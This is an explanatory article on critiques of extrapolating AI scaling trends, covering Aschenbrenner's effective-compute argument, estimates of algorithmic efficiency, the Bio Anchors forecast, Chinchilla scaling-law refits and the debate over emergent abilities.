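# Critiques of Extrapolating Scaling Trends in AI Forecasting

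## How a trend line becomes a claim about future AI

Trend extrapolation means extending a curve fitted to past data beyond those data. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) rely on it heavily because several quantities, including the computing power used to train models and the length of the tasks that models can finish, have grown at fairly steady rates for years. A forecaster measures the rate of growth, assumes it will continue, and infers what models will be able to do by some date. Critics have challenged nearly every step of this reasoning.

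*From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, makes one of the boldest cases for extrapolating AI trends. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, thought it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models would do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which is what he meant by artificial general intelligence (AGI). He wrote that accepting this required only "believing in straight lines on a graph".

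He based his trend lines on OpenAI's language models, likening GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-schooler. He estimated that the effective computing power behind a model, which counts both hardware and better algorithms, grew at least 30,000-fold over those four years. He expected roughly another 100,000-fold increase by the end of 2027 and, with it, an equally large jump in ability, from high-schooler to someone with a doctorate. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in the magazine The New Atlantis, reduces this argument to two expectations, that the inputs can grow that much again and that abilities will then improve as much as they did before. A reader can accept the first expectation and still doubt the second.

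### The quantities on the graph

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The research group Epoch AI estimates about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. On an ordinary chart with GPT-4 drawn one metre high, GPT-2 would be at most half a millimetre high. Forecasters therefore use a logarithmic axis, on which every equal step upward multiplies the quantity by the same factor. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude, or OOM. Anything that grows by a constant percentage a year makes a straight line on such an axis, which is all "straight" means in Aschenbrenner's phrase.

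A small difference in the slope of a trend line can be hard to see on a logarithmic chart, but it compounds into a large difference in the forecast. His figure for training compute, half an order of magnitude a year, multiplies the total by about 3.2 each year and by 100 in four years. A line with a slope of 0.4 looks much the same but gives a factor of about 40 after four years.

Training loss is a language model's average error in predicting text, taken over a vast number of words. If the text reads "the capital of France is Paris", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of −ln 0.5, or 0.69, on that word, while a model that gave it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates training loss to the model's size, the amount of training data or the training compute.

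Buyers care more about what a model can do than about its loss. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One benchmark, MMLU, has questions on 57 subjects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), states that GPT-3 got about 43 per cent of them right in 2020 and GPT-4 got 86.4 per cent in 2023, against roughly 90 per cent for human experts. Many leading models have since scored in the high 80s. A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are too close together to tell them apart. Its curve then flattens whether or not the models are still improving.

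### The argument in premises

Forecasts of this family differ in their data, but most of them need the same six premises.

1. A single scale can measure the inputs to AI progress.
2. Those inputs predict scores.
3. The scores measure the ability of interest.
4. The curve fitted to past data has the right shape.
5. The causes of the trend will last until the forecast date.
6. Models with tools can turn the ability into finished work.

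The conclusion is only about capability, that some AI system will be able to do a named kind of work by a stated date. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the existence of a capable system from its deployment in products and its effects on society. They note that productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after the adoption of electricity. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

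If each of the six premises independently had a 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all six held would be only 53 per cent. A false premise removes the reason for believing in that particular date, though the conclusion could still be true.

Critics object to combining hardware and algorithmic progress on a single scale, because adding up their growth assumes that they contribute independently. Kacper Saks, an engineer who builds trading systems, argues in his self-published book *The Validation Crisis* (2026) that the same few companies pay for both and can move money from one to the other. Public compute estimates are also missing for many closed systems, meaning those whose developers keep the trained model to themselves. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited 62 selected AI systems and found no public estimate for 19 of the 27 closed ones,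 including every closed system from 2026 in the sample.

One objection to predicting test scores from inputs is that scaling laws describe loss, and test scores follow loss much less dependably. Data for this step are also scarce. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to complete tasks that the model is predicted to finish with a given probability, usually 50 per cent. Costa's sample, which is not exhaustive, has only seven systems with both a time horizon and a compute estimate that could be plotted against each other.

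Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability people take it to measure. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, disputes the school-grade comparison, arguing that an ordinary high-schooler could do many jobs that GPT-4 could not, and would not invent court cases for a legal brief. The New Atlantis raises the broader concern that Aschenbrenner had reduced general intelligence to success on exams and technical problems. Scores may also mislead if a model saw the test questions in training. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options from MMLU 57 per cent of the time, which suggests that this may have happened.

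Five yearly readings of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 lie exactly on a curve that doubles every year, but also on a fourth-degree polynomial. The polynomial gives 31 for the following year, where doubling gives 32. Ten years after the first reading, the polynomial reaches 386 and the doubling curve 1,024. The five readings alone cannot show which curve is right. Real data is noisy, so even more curves are consistent with it, and *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposes a plateau as a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth.

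Aschenbrenner hedged most on the premise that the causes of the trend will last. Developers had already trained one leading model on more than 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words), while a large public crawl of the web held about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. He admitted a real chance that a lack of data would stall progress, but guessed that the laboratories would find a way round it. Kannegieter called this faith, not a solution. Kannegieter also criticised the last premise, the step from ability to finished work. Aschenbrenner relied there on what he called "unhobbling", and Kannegieter complained that he argued in the "future conditional".

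### Fixing a prediction in advance

Another complaint is about procedure and would stand even if all six premises were true. Suppose a forecaster fits a line to one benchmark score for each year from 2019 to 2023. The gap between the line and those five points is the in-sample error, which is bound to be small because the forecaster chose the line to minimize it. The 2024 score did not affect that choice, so comparing it with the line is an out-of-sample test.

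A method can pass in-sample and fail out-of-sample because of overfitting, which means it has matched the accidents of past data so closely that its predictions of new data get worse. Saks learned this by building six or seven trading strategies that earned spectacular returns on historical prices. Each time, the returns collapsed under proper validation. The risk of overfitting grows with the number of strategies tried. If someone tries two hundred and reports the best one, its returns on historical prices mostly reflect how many he tried.

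The usual remedy is a backtest, in which the forecaster fits the method on data up to, say, the end of 2021, then scores its predictions for 2022 and 2023. Backtests are limited because the forecaster already knows what happened in those years and may unintentionally prefer a method that would have predicted it. Pre-registration avoids this problem by having the forecaster publish the prediction and the method for judging it, with a date, before anyone can know the result. For example, a forecaster could pre-register "Some model will score 90 per cent on this benchmark, under its published rules, by 31 December 2027", but not "Models will be as smart as PhDs", because nobody has specified how to judge that.

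Saks finds no held-out data, no backtest, and no statement of what would count as failure in Aschenbrenner's essay. Aschenbrenner also didn't say how many other ways of dividing up progress he might have used, such as other benchmarks or an analogy other than school grades. The complaint is largely fair, but Saks overstates it when he says the growth rates come only from 2019 to 2023. Aschenbrenner took his rate for compute from about fifteen years of data and his rate for algorithms mostly from nine years of work on image recognition. His comparison of models to school grades does have a short record, of only three models. The essay also attaches dates to enough of its numbers that others have since scored some of them.

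Saks held himself to the same rule. Before calculating anything, he registered a prediction that his correction for hidden searching would widen the uncertainty around Aschenbrenner's forecast by a factor of at least 2.3. The factor came out at 1.285, and Saks reported the failure on the first pages of his book. The result weakens his case somewhat, because his own method found much less overconfidence than he had expected. Other critics' methods are also open to question. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* concedes that all its estimates, like METR's, are in-sample, and that its models have more adjustable parameters than METR's, which leaves more room for overfitting.

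### Three claims in one line

People who argue over a forecast graph often treat three claims as one: that a trend existed, that it will continue for a stated period, and that its continuation implies a specific ability.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many models on one scale of capability and finds that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. To reject that finding about the past, a critic would have to dispute the data or the scale. Three more years at the same rate would add 1.65 units and bring the best models to about 4.4 by October 2028. This is now a claim about the future, and the paper calls the extrapolation naive because it takes no account of what drives the trend. Growth in compute might slow down, or AI systems might speed up AI research. Even if the projection is right, it doesn't show what a model with a score of 4.4 could do in a week at a laboratory.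 That would take separate evidence of which scores go with which jobs.

Forecasters who mix up these claims may wrongly treat another year of the line holding as proof that the promised ability has arrived, and critics may wrongly expect the line to bend because the ability does not follow from the score. Sarma and colleagues similarly grade the available signals separately, rating trends in compute as highly robust, the continuation of scaling laws as medium, and predictions of specific dates as low. The grades reflect judgements about how consistent and independent each signal is, not how often such forecasts come true.

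### The case for trends as a default

Forecasters who extrapolate reply that everyone who plans for the future holds some expectation about AI, and that people who reject the trend line usually fall back on a sense of what machines cannot do. That sense has a poor record. In 2021, when researchers released MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, the best models solved about 5 per cent. That August, professional forecasters predicted the best score for June 2022. Aschenbrenner reports that the actual score was about 50 per cent, far above the top of their range, and that the median machine-learning researcher had been even more pessimistic.

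Defenders of extrapolation can now cite Kannegieter's own essay. In August 2024 he wrote that language models cannot reason, and he pointed to a set of abstract puzzles called ARC, on which the best model scored 43 per cent and people averaged 84. By February 2026, Sarma and colleagues report, one model was scoring about 85 per cent on the harder successor to that test. This doesn't affect his objections to the logic of the forecast, but his intuition about where the technology would get stuck did badly, and in much less time than the decade he thought the world might have to wait.

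Still, the failures of intuition support extrapolation less than its defenders suppose. Saks points out that a pessimist's being wrong does not validate an optimist's method. For example, the paper that introduced the MATH benchmark also extrapolated from the scaling trends of the day, and concluded that larger budgets and larger models would not be a practical route to strong mathematical reasoning. Aschenbrenner counts this among the sceptics' mistakes, but the mistake came from extending a trend line, or at least one based on too few of the inputs.

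A trend also cannot identify abilities that nobody is measuring yet. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) reprints a 2016 table by the computer scientist Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do. The table does not mention programming, mathematics, question answering or image generation. A forecaster with a good chart of training compute in 2016 could have expected a great deal of change, but could not have learned from the chart that programming would be part of it.

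Assuming that a trend will continue is a useful default. Aschenbrenner argues that after more than a decade of steady gains in algorithms, the burden of proof lies with whoever expects them to stop suddenly. That seems right for a measured quantity over a few years, but acting on a forecast requires stronger support. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal examined a later forecast, AI 2027, which depicts superintelligent AI arriving in 2027 and comes with five research appendices and simulation code. Before anyone bases decisions on such a model, titotal wants "strong conceptual justifications or empirical validation with existing data", and judges that this one has neither.

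## Effective compute as a single measure of inputs

Effective compute combines hardware and algorithms in one number:

E = C × A

Effective compute, E, is C times A, where C is a model's training compute and A is the factor by which better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given performance since a reference date. Suppose a certain test score took 10²⁴ FLOP with the methods of 2021 and takes 10²³ with those of 2023. A is then 10. If a developer uses 10²⁴ FLOP with the 2023 methods, E is 10²⁵, meaning that an equally good model would have needed 10²⁵ FLOP with the 2021 methods. This assumes that the factor of 10, which came from a smaller model, also holds for a larger one, and it may not.

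*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) used effective compute to plot growth in computing power and efficiency on a single graph.

### Counting orders of magnitude

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a forecaster can add the yearly growth of C and A in orders of magnitude. Aschenbrenner calls this "counting the OOMs". In *Situational Awareness*, he estimated that C and A each grow by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. Together they give four orders of magnitude in four years, a 10,000-fold increase. If A grows by only 0.2 a year, the four-year total is 2.8, or about 630-fold.

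To turn this into a date, let R be the number of orders of magnitude still to go, and let c and a be the yearly growth of C and A. The wait is R / (c + a) years. Four orders of magnitude take 4 years at the higher algorithmic rate and 5.7 at the lower one, so a forecast made at the end of 2023 moves from the end of 2027 to about September 2029. For twelve orders of magnitude, the same change adds more than five years. Equal errors in a also have unequal effects in the two directions. With R at 4, lowering a from 0.5 to 0.2 adds 1.7 years, while raising it to 0.8 removes only 0.9.

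Aschenbrenner's best guess was that effective compute would grow by about 5 orders of magnitude from GPT-4 to the end of 2027, within a range of 3 to 6, although his growth rates for compute and algorithms add up to only 4 over four years. Part of the difference may be that GPT-4 came out in March 2023, nearly five years before the end of 2027. He also thought it plausible that compute would grow by close to 3 orders of magnitude instead of 2. If compute grew by 2 over four years and algorithms added 0.2 a year, the total would be 2.8, just below his range and well short of the 4.5 to 6 he counted from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

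He had little direct evidence of how much of that last jump came from algorithms. He estimated 1 to 2 orders of magnitude. The upper end comes from the general trend of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, over four years. He chose the lower end because GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2, and because OpenAI had reportedly finished the main training of GPT-4 in 2022. He also worked backwards from OpenAI's prices, a calculation he called very naive.

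### Estimating the algorithmic factor

Researchers can't measure A from a single finished model, so they infer it by comparing models. The simplest way is to compare how much compute each model needs to reach the same performance. Hernandez and Brown took six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it matched AlexNet, a landmark model of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute required had therefore halved about every 16 months, a gain of 0.23 orders of magnitude a year.

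Aschenbrenner's 0.5 comes from later work on images and language. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that in this work the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 9 months for images (95 per cent interval, 4 to 25 months) and every 8.4 months for language models (4.5 to 14.3 months). These rates are 0.40 and 0.43 orders of magnitude a year, so rounding them up to 0.5 adds 0.3 to 0.4 orders of magnitude over four years. The uncertainty matters more than the rounding, since the interval for images runs from 0.14 to 0.90 a year and the pessimistic 0.2 in the example above is well within it.

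Aschenbrenner also pointed out that the cost of scoring about 50% on the MATH benchmark had fallen nearly 1,000-fold in less than two years. He warned that this was the cost of running a model, which may not track the cost of training one. Tadepalli cites a much lower figure for algorithms alone, which made open models about 3.2 times cheaper to run each year for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Raw prices fell faster because they also reflect cheaper hardware, changes in pricing, and developers spending more on training to make models cheaper to run.

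Another approach separates the two factors statistically. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* models capability as k × ln C + b, where C is compute, k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, the paper compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, each family trained with one recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Since exp(0.297 / 0.168) is about 6, the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year. This result is very sensitive to k. One family gave a k of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly gain, while another gave 0.12 and a twentyfold gain. When k is lower, compute explains less of the observed improvement, so the method credits more of it to algorithms. With margins of error included, estimates of the yearly gain ranged from 1-fold to 50-fold.

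Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece in the group's newsletter, collects estimates of annual growth in algorithmic efficiency that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its author's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50, though he says the guess might change from day to day. If physical compute, C, grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, that interval implies growth in effective compute of 3.2 to 8.8 orders of magnitude over four years. The author also acknowledges a weakness in one of his earlier papers, which assumed that every laboratory had equally good algorithms at any given date. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that dropping this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

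### A multiplier that changes with scale

Better measurement would not help if A has no single value. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct an earlier estimate that algorithms for language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without individual inventions and measured how much each one reduced the compute needed. Most reduced it by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying their separate savings would have predicted 21.7. These changes included the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers, which most language models now use. Even with generous allowances for inventions they did not test, the researchers could account for less than a factor of 100 at small scale.

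They then compared LSTMs and transformers at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extending these curves to the compute of leading models in 2023 gave an estimate that the switch to early transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data contributed a further factor of 3.7, and all other changes contributed 2.6. Together these multiply to about 3,360. The switch to transformers and the better balance, whose benefits both depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of this gain when it is measured in orders of magnitude.

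This matters for a forecast because the measured efficiency gain, A, can grow without any new invention. Suppose the older method's loss, measured above the lowest level it can reach, falls as C to the power −p, and the newer method's as C to the power −q, with q larger than p. To match a newer model trained on C, the older method needs compute proportional to C to the power q/p. A is that compute divided by C, so it grows as C to the power (q/p − 1). If q is a third larger than p, every tenfold increase in C raises A by a factor of 2.2.

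The measured rate of progress then depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider ever larger transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each word. The efficiency advantage of these models over LSTMs grows 63 per cent a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. A forecaster who adds 0.5 orders of magnitude a year for algorithms to 0.5 for compute treats the two as separate sources of growth, but some of the algorithmic growth would stop if compute stopped growing. Using an earlier version of these results, Tadepalli estimates the part of algorithmic growth that does not depend on scale at 0.04 orders of magnitude a year, enough for a 1.4-fold gain in four years.

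This criticism of extrapolation itself relies on a long extrapolation, from LSTM experiments below 10¹⁷ FLOP to a headline result at about 10²² FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues also admit that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap, and they did no experiments on training data, which may be the source of much of the progress. Epoch AI calculates that a tenfold gain each year would amount to a factor of a million over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which is hard to attribute to designs that look so similar. Developers have also replaced raw web text with filtered and synthetic text, and they train small models on the outputs of large ones, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability for 3 per cent of the training compute, but that figure excludes the compute used to train the larger model, on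 which DistilBERT depended. The newsletter also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

Forecasters who use effective compute know about some of these problems. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, acknowledges that a single dimension cannot capture gains that vary with scale, and that better algorithms may reduce the compute needed for existing abilities faster than they create new ones. *GATE* keeps the concept because better algorithms have clearly improved AI systems and because major laboratories use effective compute in their planning. These are good reasons to include A in a model, but they do not support any particular value for it.

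### Missing data and doubtful conversions

Physical compute (C) is easier to define than algorithmic efficiency (A), but outsiders increasingly have to guess it. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 spans a factor of five, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, which is more than a year of growth at Aschenbrenner's rate. Most of the closed systems in Costa's audit have no public estimate. Uncertainty about C also makes A uncertain, because most methods infer A from the improvement that compute doesn't explain.

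A also differs between developers, so one trend line for the whole industry cannot represent every company. Magic, an AI company, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times fewer FLOP. If efficiency in the industry triples each year, a factor of 50 equals about three and a half years of progress.

Converting inference compute, which a model uses when it answers questions, into training compute is harder still. Aschenbrenner used a result from the board game Hex, where 1.2 orders of magnitude more compute during play could replace one order of magnitude of training compute. He reasoned that if language models behaved the same way, four orders of magnitude more inference compute would be worth about three of training. In a different estimate, cited by Tadepalli, developers use one to two orders of magnitude more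 training compute to save one of inference. At that rate, four orders of magnitude of inference compute would replace between four and eight of training. Nobody has shown that either rate holds over such a wide range, and it probably varies with the task.

Even a perfect value of E would not justify the human labels on Aschenbrenner's graph. He conceded that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed", but his forecast still needs the comparison, which requires equal increases in effective compute to correspond to equal increases in ability. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* explains why scores don't provide a unit for measuring ability in this way. If someone's chance of beating you on a maths test rises from 50 to 73 per cent and then to 88 per cent, they have not necessarily gained the same amount of mathematical ability each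 time. A statistical model may treat the two steps as equal, but its builder chose that assumption.

### The case of Bio Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors ("Bio Anchors") shows how much one wrong growth rate can change a forecast date for AGI. Cotra estimated the compute needed to train an AGI using several comparisons with biology, including the computing capacity of the human brain and all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. She took a weighted average of these estimates and divided it by the effective compute available to find how much effective compute had to grow. Her median date for AGI was in the early 2050s.

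According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Ajeya Cotra's inputs implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but the rate measured from 2020 to 2025 was 10.7-fold. She was close on spending and on the price of computing, though she did not account for training runs getting longer. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, which she estimated at 30 per cent a year, compared with 200 per cent in the later data. That error accounts for roughly three quarters of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude. If the gap is twelve orders of magnitude, then by simple division closing it would take 22 years at her growth rate and 12 at the measured one.

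Cotra's main source was the AlexNet study by Hernandez and Brown. A halving every 16 months would have given her 68 per cent a year, but she slowed it further because researchers could optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody could yet do so for AGI. About a third of her error on algorithms came from this adjustment, and the rest came from relying on the study. Astral Codex Ten explains that matching AlexNet had become easy, with few savings left to find, while work at the frontier still offered plenty. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this component than on the other three main components of her model.

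In 2023 Tom Davidson extended her model to include AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put the newer growth figures into Davidson's version and got 2030. So 13 of the 23 years come from the newer figures and 10 from the change of model. Astral Codex Ten remarks that 2030 matches current opinion, but this doesn't confirm the date, because current opinion could also be wrong.

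Cotra's report gave less than a 10 per cent chance to a date as early as today's median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research traced this overconfidence to the use of single fixed values, rather than ranges, for key inputs such as algorithmic efficiency. Tadepalli used ranges in a model of whether AI research could keep accelerating without more computing power or human researchers. The acceleration occurred in 49 per cent of 200,000 runs with randomly drawn inputs. It never occurred in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85 per cent of the fastest fifth. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

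### Checking the two trends

Defenders of effective compute reply that researchers can check physical compute and algorithmic efficiency separately, as they did with Cotra's inputs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that compute, data and algorithmic efficiency have driven AI's long-run progress, and cites scaling laws that held over six orders of magnitude.

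Open models allow fairly direct tests of algorithmic progress. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply in an online debate on the subject, compares three model families, including Gopher from 2021 and Cerebras-GPT from 2023, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most likely continuation of a text, the comparison shows a more than tenfold reduction in the compute needed for the same score, without distillation or synthetic data. Epoch AI similarly compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a later open model trained with the same amount of compute. The later model does much better on MMLU, which implies that efficiency rose two- to fivefold a year.

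*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, notes that three sources put the halving time at 8, 6 and 7½ months. Their agreement is weaker than it looks because the second figure is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the third comes from the price of running models rather than the compute used to train them.

The table shows how long it would take to gain four orders of magnitude of effective compute at different estimates of A, if C grows by 0.5 a year.

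| Estimate of A | Gain per year | OOMs per year | Years to gain 4 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-independent part only (Tadepalli) | 1.1× | 0.04 | 7.4 |
| AlexNet-level images (Hernandez and Brown) | 1.7× | 0.23 | 5.5 |
| Reconstruction from inventions (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.1× | 0.32 | 4.9 |
| Language models, 2012–2023 (Tadepalli) | 2.7× | 0.43 | 4.3 |
| Combined benchmarks (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 6× | 0.78 | 3.1 |
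| Best guess including later training stages (Epoch AI) | 10× | 1.0 | 2.7 |

Except in the first row, which deliberately leaves out most of the gains, the estimated wait is between about two and a half and five and a half years. These estimates support the direction of Aschenbrenner's argument and show that 0.5 was not an extreme choice, but they give much less support to a particular year.

His rate for compute now looks low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the training compute of the largest models grows about fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. Adding the 0.32 from Gundlach and colleagues gives about his total of one order of magnitude a year. However, they attribute most of that 0.32 to using more compute, so slower growth in compute would shrink both terms.

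## From training loss to test scores

Forecasters need two formulas to predict a model's ability from compute. One relates compute to training loss, and the other relates loss to a benchmark score.

### The scaling law for loss

L(C) = c·C^(−γ) + h

L is the training loss and C is the training compute. The constant h is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. It is above zero because no model can be certain of the next word in ordinary text. c sets how far the loss lies above h, and the exponent γ sets how fast that excess shrinks as compute grows. When L − h is plotted against C on logarithmic axes, the result is a straight line with slope −γ. A forecaster therefore has to estimate h as well as the slope.

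*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fitted this formula to models from a 2022 DeepMind study, with γ fixed at 1/6, and got c = 1,710 and h = 1.76. With these values, every tenfold increase in compute leaves 68 per cent of the loss above h. The predicted loss is 2.30 at 10²¹ FLOP, 2.13 at 10²², 2.01 at 10²³ and 1.93 at 10²⁴, so the last tenfold increase lowers it by only 0.08. The curve passes almost exactly through its seven data points, but none of the training runs behind it used as much as 10²³ FLOP, so the last two values are extrapolations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises treating such a law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem, because the slope differs from one experimental regime to another.

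### How researchers revised the fits

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues made these power laws famous in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that loss fell smoothly with model size, data and compute, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. They concluded from the exponents that extra compute should go mostly toward a larger model. For ten times the compute, they recommended 5.5 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

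Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that model size and training data should each grow about 3.2 times when compute grows tenfold. To check this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, over seven points better than Gopher.

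Kaplan and colleagues' advice was mistaken even though their trend fit well over seven orders of magnitude. Hoffmann and colleagues traced the mistake partly to the learning rate, the size of the adjustments a model makes during training, which developers lower over the course of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used a schedule of one length for all their models and treated the loss partway through as the result of a shorter run. A run planned to be short would have lowered its learning rate by then and reached a better loss, so they underestimated how well models train on less data, which distorted their estimate of the trade-off between model size and data. Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight curve in the relationship at larger sizes.

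The Chinchilla paper contained an error of its own. One of its three methods fitted a formula with separate terms for parameters, N, and training tokens, D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E plays the part of h. If a developer divides compute between N and D in the best way, this reduces to the simpler law, with γ equal to αβ/(α + β). Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure, then fitted the formula again. The original fit and the new one are:

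- Original: L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.339 + 410.7/D^0.285
- Refit: L = 1.82 + 482.0/N^0.348 + 2,085.4/D^0.366

The original optimiser, the program that searches for the best constants, stopped too early because the DeepMind team had averaged the errors over data points instead of summing them, and the smaller numbers triggered its stopping rule. One of the lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explained an implausibly narrow confidence interval, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent that governs the best model size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind probably had fewer than 500. The DeepMind team also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print, which inflated the data term by about 13 per cent at typical dataset sizes.

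The original formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter. The refit gives about 20, which matches DeepMind's other two methods and the ratio used to train Chinchilla. For Chinchilla's own size and data, the two formulas give similar losses, 1.92 and 1.97, but they diverge at larger scales. A loss of 1.80 takes about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the original fit, but no amount of compute reaches it under the refit, which puts the minimum loss at 1.82. That estimate has a standard error of 0.03, so a loss of 1.80 may still be possible.

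Later work has mostly supported the advice to scale model size and data together. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found discrepancies of up to 15.2 per cent in the model sizes, which hardly changed the result. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) again put the exponent for model size near 0.50, with an interval about 0.045 wide. The exact ratio of tokens to parameters is less certain, since *Neural Scaling Universality* gets about 36 from Chinchilla data by fixing the exponents in advance. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in the most popular of DeepMind's three methods, which fits a parabola to the losses at each compute budget.

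Fitted exponents seem reliable enough for planning a training run somewhat larger than the last one. Anyone who extends them over many orders of magnitude should vary the exponents and the loss floor together, because different combinations fit the same data almost equally well.

### Why a smooth loss can produce a sudden score

To turn loss into a benchmark score, forecasters usually fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

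score = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the score from guessing, a is the difference between b and the highest attainable score, and L₀ is the loss at which a model scores halfway between the two. The steepness, k, is negative because scores rise as loss falls. Some forecasters use the logarithm of compute instead of loss.

An invented test has four answer options, so b is 25 per cent and a is 75. Its L₀ is 2.07 and its k is −40. The losses calculated above give the following scores.

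| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.30 | 25% |
| 10²² | 2.13 | 31% |
| 10²³ | 2.01 | 94% |
| 10²⁴ | 1.93 | 100% |

The loss falls by less at each step, yet the score rises by 63 points between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP. A forecaster who had only the first two models would have little reason to expect this rise. If L₀ were 1.95 instead, the rise would come at about ten times as much compute, but the score at 10²¹ FLOP would still be 25 per cent. Scores near the guessing level are therefore almost no help in predicting when models will start to exceed it.

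### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected abilities that language models seemed to acquire suddenly at a certain scale, which they called emergent. Smaller models all performed about equally badly, so the jump could not be predicted from their scores. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump often comes from the choice of metric.

Suppose a problem has a 30-digit answer and the marker gives credit only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right independently with probability 0.80, it solves 0.1 per cent of the problems. At 0.90 it solves 4 per cent, at 0.95 it solves 21 per cent, and at 0.98 it solves 55 per cent. Scoring each digit separately would show steady improvement.

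This explains many jumps, but they still matter. Someone who needs a working program or a correct dose needs the whole answer to be right, and that is the measure that jumps. Forecasting the smooth quantity and then converting it helps, but the conversion magnifies errors. If the forecast accuracy for single digits is 0.97 and the actual accuracy is 0.95, the forecaster will predict that the model solves 40 per cent of problems when it solves only 21 per cent.

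Even a better metric does not make every task predictable. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out that some tasks improve steadily with scale while others level off. On some, performance gets worse as models grow, a pattern known as inverse scaling, and on a few it worsens before it recovers. They conclude that no simple family of curves covers all these patterns.

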